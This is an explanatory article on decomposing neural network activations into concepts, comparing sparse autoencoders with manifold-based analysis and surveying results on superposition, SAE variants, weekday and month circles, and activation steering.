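# Sparse autoencoders and manifold-based analysis: two ways to decompose neural network activations into concepts

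## What it means to decompose an activation

A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, try to split these lists into parts that stand for recognisable concepts. Sparse autoencoders and manifold-based analysis are two ways to do this. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that rebuilds each list as a sum of a few fixed directions, ideally one per concept. Manifold-based analysis starts from the claim that some concepts, such as colour and the days of the week, lie on curves or surfaces that no single direction can represent.

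*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. Choosing between directions and shapes is part of the first step, and a poor decomposition undermines the other two.

### Activations and directions

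A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer produces at a given token is an *activation*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

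Here $h_l$ is the activation after layer $l$. The term $a_l$ comes from an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m_l$ comes from a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. The activation is a running total of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the *residual stream*. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which many experiments in this field use, has 4,096.

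An activation in that model is therefore a point in a space with 4,096 axes, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. Elhage and colleagues give a reason not to expect each axis to have its own meaning, with the 212th number, say, tracking the day of the week. Every layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another. One could rotate the whole space, rotate all those maps to match, and have a model that behaves identically. The axes are arbitrary in this sense, so a concept could lie at any angle to them.

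The field talks about *directions*, which are arrows of length one that can point anywhere. A *linear combination* of directions is a sum of multiples of them, such as three of one plus half of another. The *span* of a set of directions is the set of all their linear combinations. One direction spans a line, and two different ones span a plane unless they point exactly opposite ways. Each span is a flat set through the origin, called a *subspace*.

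### More directions than dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard first tool for choosing directions. It takes a cloud of activations, finds the direction along which the cloud varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most of what remains, and so on. Keeping the first few components gives a low-dimensional picture of the cloud. The usual score for such a picture, or for any other reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of activations $x$ with mean $\bar{x}$, is the variance explained:

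$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Guessing the average every time scores 0.

PCA ranks directions by variance, so the first component may miss the concept a researcher is studying. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" and ran PCA on the activations at the day's name. The first component mostly tracked the hour. The weekdays formed a ring in the plane of the second and third components, where differences between weekdays accounted for 96% of the variance.

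A more serious limit is that PCA cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, and those directions are all perpendicular. A model with 4,096 dimensions presumably has to represent far more than 4,096 concepts. The *superposition* hypothesis holds that networks do this by using slightly overlapping directions for different concepts, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Finding such directions requires an *overcomplete* dictionary, one with more entries than the space has dimensions. Each entry, called an *atom*, is a fixed direction together with a number for how active it is.

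An overcomplete dictionary can describe the same point in many ways. Take three directions in a plane, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with equal lengths and spaced 120 degrees apart. They sum to zero, so the point $2a$ is also $3a + b + c$, $4a + 2b + 2c$, and infinitely many other combinations. All of these reconstruct the point exactly, so choosing between them requires a criterion other than accuracy. The usual one is *sparsity*, a preference for the description with the fewest active atoms, which here is $2a$. The idea comes from older work on vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that an algorithm that looks for sparse descriptions of natural images arrives at edge-like patterns resembling those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to.

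Sparsity is at least plausible for language. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The headline involves only a handful of concepts (tennis, two named players, a championship match, England and a decisive victory) out of the enormous number that other headlines might involve. An SAE learns its dictionary from a large sample of activations by balancing accurate reconstruction against sparsity.

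### Manifolds, and how many numbers they need

A *manifold* is a shape that looks like ordinary flat space when one zooms in far enough. The Earth's surface, for example, curves through three dimensions, but any small patch of it fits on a flat map. A manifold's *intrinsic* dimension is how many numbers are needed to locate a point on it (two for the Earth's surface). Its *ambient* dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it (three for the Earth's surface).

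For a ray, a half-line starting at the origin, the intrinsic and ambient dimensions are both one. A concept with only a direction and a strength has this shape. A circle also has intrinsic dimension one, since an angle locates any point on it, but it needs a plane to lie in, so its ambient dimension is two. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, is a curve too, so its intrinsic dimension is one, but its ambient dimension is three.

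The gap between the counts can be much wider. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the way three language models represent a number $a$ with a generalised helix. It consists of one straight-line term in $a$ plus a pair of terms,

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),$$

for each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period this would be an ordinary helix. With four, the curve can spread over as many as nine dimensions, though the single number $a$ still fixes every point on it. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, whose method looks for concepts inside small flat subspaces, accordingly have to assume a low ambient dimension separately. A low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee it.

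Interpretability papers use the word "manifold" loosely. Researchers have a finite set of activations that appears to lie near some curve or surface, and they fit that curve or surface to the data. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit in a footnote to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the term is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it for curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and they adopt the strict mathematical definition only as a working assumption.

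### Two descriptions of the week

In the sentence "On Tuesday, she missed her train", much of the activation at "Tuesday" has nothing to do with weekdays. The question is how to describe the part that relates to weekdays.

With one direction per day, the dictionary holds seven atoms. At "Tuesday", the Tuesday atom is active and the other six are inactive. This records which day it is and how strongly the model represents it, and it can also represent two days at once, as in a shop that opens on Tuesdays and Thursdays. But it does not record the order of the week. If the seven directions are perpendicular, every day is equally far from every other, so Tuesday is no closer to Wednesday than to Saturday. If they are not perpendicular, the angles between them may well encode the order, but a list of active atoms does not include the angles. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* criticizes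 dictionaries of directions in general for treating an activation as a "bag of features" and leaving the arrangement of those features unexplained.

The other description puts the days on a circle. Number them from 0 to 6 and place day $\alpha$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

Neighbouring days are now 0.87 apart, days two steps apart 1.56, and days three steps apart 1.95. The circle uses two directions instead of seven. Sunday is next to Monday, and moving forward three days is a rotation of three-sevenths of a turn. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekday circles of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

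A circle of fixed radius cannot represent strength, which varies in real activations. In the data of Engels and colleagues, the radius varies with strength, so the structure is closer to a cone. A circle also cannot represent two days at once. The sum of the points for Tuesday and Thursday lies exactly in the direction of Wednesday, 1.25 times as far out, so a model could not distinguish "Tuesday and Thursday" from "Wednesday" within that plane.

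A circle fitted to the seven days of the week also includes the stretch between Monday and Tuesday, whether or not the model uses it. Engels and colleagues found the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, although phrases like "very late on Monday" did shift the activation towards the next day. In the most recent test, Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model uses the ring as seven separate states that happen to be in calendar order.

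Reconstruction accuracy does not settle which decomposition is right. If the seven days of the week lay exactly at the corners of a regular heptagon, the best single direction would explain only half the variance, so one direction could not represent the whole week. But two directions spanning the plane would give an $R^2$ of 1, and so would seven atoms pointing from the centre to the corners. The two-direction dictionary is smaller, while the seven-atom dictionary is sparser because each day activates only one atom. The seven atoms can also reconstruct a point on the circle halfway between Monday and Tuesday, with the Monday and Tuesday atoms each active at 0.55. The same vector can therefore be described as a single value midway between two days or as two concepts at partial strength.

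### The unit and the rule of combination

Accuracy alone doesn't determine which decomposition to choose, so the choice also depends on assumptions from outside the data. Fel and colleagues describe a decomposition method as a hypothesis about the process that generates activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) had already made this point about SAEs. For example, one popular design activates the same number of atoms for every input, which amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same dimension. If some concepts are rays and others are planes, that design will represent some of them badly, and the user may not be able to tell from its output.

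Written out, the hypothesis behind directions is

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M,$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed directions, the $z_i$ are their strengths, $M$ is far larger than the number of dimensions, and only a few of the $z_i$ differ from zero for any one input. This is the *linear representation hypothesis*, and it is no relic. Peng and colleagues made it the single postulate of their theory in October 2026. The hypothesis behind shapes, which Bhalla and colleagues call an *additive mixture of manifolds*, is

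$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where $S$ is a small set of active manifolds and each of them contributes one point. If every manifold is a ray, this turns back into the first formula. An intermediate version, which *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) adopts, gives each concept its own flat subspace and lets it take any value there. Once the unit is larger than a ray, a description has two jobs: identifying which units are present, and locating the activation within each.

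All three versions add their units together. Earlier definitions combined this rule with the choice of unit, but Chris Olah separated the two in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). In Olah's sense, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and if making a feature more intense scales its vector. Neither condition requires a feature to be one-dimensional. Olah considers the rule a much deeper claim than the choice of unit. Most interpretability work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but if addition and scaling failed, it would be "back to the drawing board". There is some evidence that they can fail. Hindupur and colleagues cite "onion" features, where what a vector encodes depends on its magnitude. In most of the debate since 2024, though, researchers have assumed addition and argued about the unit.

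That argument is hard to state precisely because each side can restate the other's descriptions in its own terms. Olah points out that every point on a manifold defines a ray, so a manifold is something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. With enough directions, one can cover any shape. The open question is whether the network computes with individual directions or whether they are arbitrary slices that the method cuts from a larger object. Olah suggested testing for continuity. If a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would count in favour of a single feature with several dimensions.

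The answer matters in practice to people who want to monitor or control models. Monitoring for signs of dangerous reasoning is simple if the relevant concept is one direction, because a single number is enough to track it. If the concept is a curve, the SAE atoms that reconstruct it may not look related. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers have produced much of the recent work on manifolds, describes in *The World Inside Neural Networks* a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore". The atoms that reconstruct this curve have 23 automatically generated labels, including words beginning with "Hor", legal party names and descriptions of triangles, but none mentions rhyme.

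For control, the usual method is *steering*, which means changing an activation during computation to change the output, typically by moving the activation along a straight line. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved weekday activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one day to another. The model's answer jumped between days that are not neighbours when they moved along a straight line, but passed through the days in order when they followed the fitted curve. Gupta and colleagues found that this smooth progress depends on steering close to the output. When they steered at layer 2 instead, the answer stayed the same while the activation was near each day, then changed abruptly on the way to the next.

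## Sparse autoencoders and the idea of one direction per concept, 2022–2024

The hypothesis that each concept has its own direction grew out of two older lines of work, on images and on words. Olshausen and Field's 1996 algorithm for images minimised both the reconstruction error and a penalty for using many patterns at once, as SAE training still does. In a 1997 paper, they used an overcomplete dictionary.

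In the work on words, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained small networks in 2013 that gave each word a vector, and found that arithmetic on the vectors tracked meaning. Starting from "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen". The arrow from "man" to "woman" is then roughly the same as the arrow from "king" to "queen", so gender has a direction. (The result is somewhat weaker than it sounds, since the usual test does not accept any of the three input words as the answer.)

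In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) turned findings of this kind into a general claim about neural networks. Under their version of the linear representation hypothesis, an activation can be described in terms of features that each make sense independently of the others, and each feature corresponds to a direction. The features can be complicated functions of the input, but the activation must be a linear function of the features' strengths.

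Elhage and colleagues had three reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. First, a neuron computes a weighted sum, so it responds more strongly the better its input matches a template, which naturally produces a graded response along a fixed direction. Second, the next layer can read a direction in one step, whereas other formats would take several layers to decode. Third, separate directions may help a network apply what it has learned about one feature to combinations it has never seen. Elhage and colleagues thought other formats were possible but generally inefficient, and they discussed multidimensional features in an appendix.

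### Superposition

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. The overlap of two directions is their dot product (multiply the matching entries and add up the results), which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. By a standard bound, a space with $d$ dimensions can hold at least

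$$e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

directions without any pair overlapping by more than $\varepsilon$. For $d = 4096$, that guarantees about 28,000 directions if overlaps of 0.1 are acceptable, and about ten billion if overlaps of 0.15 are.

Superposition causes interference between features. When a layer measures one feature with a dot product, the result also includes a little of every other active feature. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1 in random directions in a $d$-dimensional space, the error is around $\sqrt{k/d}$. For $d = 4{,}096$, the error is about 0.11 with 50 other active features, which is small next to a true signal of 1, but about 1.1 with 5,000, which is enough to hide the signal. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

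To see whether training actually produces such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model. It compresses a list of $n$ feature strengths $x$ into a smaller vector $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. Each strength is zero with some fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss counts errors on important features more heavily.

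With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity. When all five features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, one feature active at strength 1 produces readings of 1 for itself, 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for each of the other two. Adding an offset of −0.31 and then applying ReLU removes the four false readings and leaves the true one at 0.69. Without the ReLU, the model never stored more features than it had dimensions.

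Real networks do not necessarily switch abruptly from one arrangement to the other. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) revisits the same toy model and describes an intermediate phase. In this phase, the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap, but it still leaves some features out.

The toy model shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training. It is much weaker evidence about what a language model's features look like, because the experimenters supplied the features and made each one a single number. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

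### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a language model stores its features in superposition, recovering them means working backwards from a short vector to a much longer list of feature strengths. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, studies when sparsity makes this possible, but finding the exact answer can take an impractical amount of computation. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a weaker method has an advantage. A language model can't be solving hard search problems at every layer, so a very powerful algorithm might find features that the model itself has no access to. They used an SAE, which closely resembles a layer of the model and scales to billions of examples.

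An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(xW), \qquad \hat{x} = zD$$

Here $x$ is an activation with $d$ numbers. The encoder matrix $W$ turns it into a code $z$ with $c$ numbers, none of them negative, where $c$ is usually much larger than $d$. Each row of $D$ is the direction of one atom, with length one. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code. Most versions also add learned offsets to both steps. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to minimise

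$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

over a large sample of activations. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes the entries of the code towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets how hard. Fixing the atoms at length one closes a loophole: the SAE could otherwise make the code small and the atoms long, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser. Nobody labels the concepts in advance, and the language model itself does not change.

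The three directions from the earlier example, $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $c = (-0.5, -0.87)$, lie 120 degrees apart in a plane and can serve as atoms. An encoder with $W = D^T$ measures an activation's overlap with each atom. For $x = (2, 0)$, the overlaps are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU gives the code $z = (2, 0, 0)$, and the decoder returns $2a = (2, 0)$, which equals $x$ exactly. The penalty is $2\lambda$, while the equivalent description $3a + b + c$ would have a penalty of $5\lambda$.

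Now suppose two atoms are active, so $x = 2a + b = (1.5, 0.87)$. The overlaps of $x$ with the three atoms are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, the code is $(1.5, 0, 0)$, and the reconstruction is $(1.5, 0)$. The encoder misses $b$ because $a$ and $b$ point partly in opposite directions, and two units of $a$ cancel one unit of $b$. A search through all codes would have found $(2, 1, 0)$, but the encoder makes only one pass, so it relies on the atoms having small overlaps with each other. Three atoms in a plane overlap heavily, but with typical overlaps of 0.016 the same effect is minor.

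### Variants

The L1 penalty is meant to reduce the number of active atoms, but it also penalizes their strength, so training makes every active atom a bit weaker than it should be. Most later designs separate choosing which atoms are active from measuring their strength.

The table applies each rule to the same made-up encoder outputs for two tokens and four atoms.

| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
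| Encoder output before any rule | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 1.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 |
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 1.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| ReLU with an offset of −0.5 | 2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, two atoms per token | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, two atoms on average | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |

Plain ReLU lets weak, probably spurious values through. A negative offset removes them but weakens everything else.

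TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adapted it from an older design and used it on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its weakness is that every token gets the same number of atoms, regardless of how much there is to describe.

BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so it fixes only the average number of active atoms per token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), some tokens used a single atom and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so that one token's code doesn't depend on which other tokens are processed with it.

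JumpReLU gives each atom its own learned threshold. Values below it become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, which depends on how many atoms are active, regardless of their strength. The thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change to one usually has no effect on the loss and occasionally makes it jump. They solved this by estimating the average effect from values close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity. But users can't choose the sparsity directly and have to find a suitable penalty by trial and error.

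Matryoshka SAEs change the loss and can use any of these rules. Large dictionaries tend to replace broad atoms with narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore required several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own:

$$\sum_{m \in \{m_1 < m_2 < \dots < c\}} \lVert x - z_{1:m} D_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

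The first $m_1$ atoms have to reconstruct the activation as well as possible without the later ones, which favours general concepts and lets the later atoms specialise. This makes overall reconstruction slightly worse.

### The assumptions behind the method

Bhalla and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis as a model of how activations arise, and the SAE as its inverse. The decoder computes the weighted sum that the hypothesis describes, and the encoder maps the activation back to the strengths.

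An SAE therefore shares the hypothesis's assumption that a concept has one dimension. Each atom is scaled by a single non-negative number, so its contribution always lies on a ray. If a model put "hot" and "cold" at opposite ends of a line, the SAE would need two atoms for them. A concept that takes two coordinates to describe also needs several atoms.

A sparse autoencoder also assumes that concepts combine by addition, since each atom contributes the same direction whatever else is active. The sparsity penalty, or the limit on the number of active atoms, reflects a further assumption that few concepts are present at once.

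Because these assumptions are part of the design, an SAE returns directions for any set of points, so finding them is not evidence that the network uses them. Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active atom per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". The case for SAEs therefore had to rest on whether people could understand the atoms and whether changing an atom changed the model's behaviour as expected, neither of which SAEs were trained for.

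### The results of 2023 and 2024

The experiments that persuaded many researchers are now two to three years old, but SAEs remain in use. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), for example, proposes a new way to train them, and Bhalla and colleagues cite work that used them to look for biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To measure how understandable an atom was, they gave GPT-4 passages on which the atom was active and asked it to describe the atom. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the atom's activity on other text, and the atom's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. They compared 150 atoms per layer with 150 directions from each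 of several other methods, including PCA, independent component analysis (ICA), random directions and the model's own axes.

The atoms scored far higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Individual scores were also modest. The first five atoms in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The atom that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W and words that begin with it.

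They also ran a causal test in which the model had to complete sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is "Bob". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded the atoms' activity, and copied the values for a few selected atoms into the original run. Copying atoms changed the model's prediction to "Vanessa" with fewer and smaller edits than copying principal components did. An autoencoder without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the sparsity seems to have mattered.

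The SAE's reconstructions still lost a lot of information. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with them raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40. When the researchers varied the penalty, accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity increased, with no point at which the trade-off suddenly got worse. They took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is the correct one.

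Bricken and colleagues studied one tiny model in much more depth. It had a single layer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion of its activations, and most of their analysis concerns an SAE with 4,096 atoms.

One of its atoms responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this atom is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron is as specific to Arabic, and the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a matching atom whose activity correlated with the first at 0.91, which suggests that the atom reflects something models reliably learn.

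One member of the team rated a broader sample of atoms and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median atom scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE. Many of its atoms responded to a single token, and the rest made little sense, so the original model's interpretable atoms were not just a by-product of patterns in the text.

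Bricken and colleagues left open whether such features are fundamental to networks or only a convenient description of them. They also found over a hundred atoms in one dictionary that mainly respond to the word "the" in different contexts, and suggested that these might form a two-dimensional family, with one coordinate for the token and one for the context.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would still work on a large model by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms. Fewer than 300 atoms were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

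The best-known atom responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its strongest activity is nearly always on mentions of the bridge. It also responds to descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the team held the atom at ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another atom responds to bugs in Python, C and Scheme, but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary prose. Raising its value made the model report an error in correct code. When the team set it far below zero, the model gave the output that a piece of buggy code would have produced if corrected.

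This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour in line with their labels. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally operates, because ten times the natural maximum is far outside the normal range. It also doesn't test whether concepts in general are one-dimensional. The most striking examples are a bridge, a script and a kind of mistake, which can each be more or less present, so a single number can describe them well.

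The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but even the largest SAE had atoms for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts needed larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would get its own atom only in a dictionary with around a billion working atoms. About 65% of the atoms in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of 10 million tokens.

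Gao and colleagues reduced this waste to 7% in a 16-million-atom SAE for GPT-4, but how well the SAE preserved the model's performance depended heavily on the measure. A common score compares the damage from using the SAE's reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activation. Their SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance on that score, but deleting the activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction would score well. With the reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

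They also found that the error did not seem to be approaching zero as the dictionaries grew. Their curves fitted much better when they included a constant error that adding atoms would not remove. Some of this error may be noise. They also considered that activations might contain other kinds of structure.

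## Circular features and the first tests of irreducibility, 2024

In May 2024, Engels and colleagues asked whether some concepts need several dimensions, and how to tell. The second question is harder because anyone can group two unrelated directions and call the result a two-dimensional feature. Their definition therefore had to exclude such groups.

### When a feature counts as irreducible

In their definition, a feature is a function $f$ that maps each input on which it is active to a point with $d_f$ coordinates. The feature is *reducible* if one can shift and rotate the axes so that the coordinates fall into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that satisfy at least one of two conditions.

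One condition is that the groups are statistically independent, which makes the feature *separable*:

$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

Engels and colleagues give the example of a place's latitude and longitude. The two nearly always occur together, but if knowing one doesn't help predict the other, they are two features that share an input.

The other condition is that the feature is a *mixture*. A fraction $w$ of the points lies in a smaller space where $b$ is zero, and the rest lie outside it:

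$$p(a, b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1 - w)\,p_2(a, b)$$

Here $\delta(b)$ is a spike at $b = 0$. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis, because a text about a poodle would be nonzero only on the poodle axis. Seven perpendicular weekday directions would be a mixture for the same reason.

A feature is *irreducible* if no shift and rotation satisfies either condition. One example is a feature spread evenly around the unit circle. Its two coordinates are never independent, because $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ however the axes are rotated, and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

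Real activations are noisy and never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced each condition with a number. The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations:

$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing $a$ reveals about $b$, and it is zero if the two are independent. For a two-dimensional cloud of points, the separability index is the lowest mutual information found across 1,000 angles, with the points sorted into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle. Despite its name, a high index means that the feature is hard to separate.

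The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

The direction $v$ and the offset $c$ determine where the band lies. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the band extends on either side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. In a test on synthetic data, the best band contained 64% of the points of a mixture and 18% of the points of a feature that was not a mixture. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

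Engels and colleagues also revised the superposition hypothesis so that each feature gets a small subspace instead of a direction, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular to each other. They proved that the number of subspaces that fit can still grow exponentially with the dimension of the activations, but doubling the number of dimensions per feature divides the exponent in their lower bound by four. If that bound is close to the true maximum, training should strongly favor representing each feature in as few dimensions as possible.

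### Clustering atoms to find circles

SAE atoms are one-dimensional by design, but the argument is that a group of them can reveal a multi-dimensional feature such as a circle. Two atoms could span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active on nearly every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. If the dictionary is large enough, the SAE can achieve a lower loss with many atoms that point to different parts of the circle, only a few of them active at a time. These atoms overlap heavily with each other and little with the rest of the dictionary, so grouping atoms by their overlap should recover the plane.

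This worked on toy data. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with 64 atoms on points from two circles in perpendicular planes, and the two resulting clusters matched the planes exactly.

Engels et al. sorted about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 atoms to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with an overlap below 0.5, which left roughly 2,700 clusters. They then reconstructed the activations from one cluster's atoms at a time, ran PCA on the reconstructions, and inspected the plots for about 500 GPT-2 clusters and 2,000 Mistral clusters.

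In GPT-2, researchers found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each set arranged in order around a circle. In Mistral, they found the days of the week and the months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

Engels and colleagues then used the indices to check whether a computer would have picked out the same clusters. For each GPT-2 cluster, they computed both indices in the plane of the first and second principal components, then the second and third, and so on up to the fifth, and averaged each index across the planes. When they ranked the clusters by $S(1 - M)$, the weekdays came 9th out of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. With a different way of combining the indices, the months fell to 105th.

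The circles score well on the indices, but so do other clusters. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had found so few interpretable examples. They may have failed to understand some of the high-scoring clusters, most such features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or few such features may exist.

### Moving a day around the circle

A model may contain a circle without using it, so Engels and colleagues tested for use with date arithmetic, a task where moving around the circle would help. A typical prompt was "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Seven days and seven durations give 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations give 144 month prompts.

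| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, respectively. GPT-2 therefore has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so finding a circle in a model's activations is not enough to show what the model computes. The two larger models failed at the same kind of problem when it was written as plain modular addition, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

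The intervention changed the activation at the day's name. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activations to a circle, with each day at its proper angle. They then moved the point, for example from Monday's position to Thursday's, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. If the model uses the position in this plane to identify the day, its answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Saturday. They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

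In the early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. This is strong evidence that the plane contains enough information about the day for the model to use. The intervention also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components, but that comparison is less fair because the researchers left the rest of the activation unchanged in that case, and it could still contain information about the original day.

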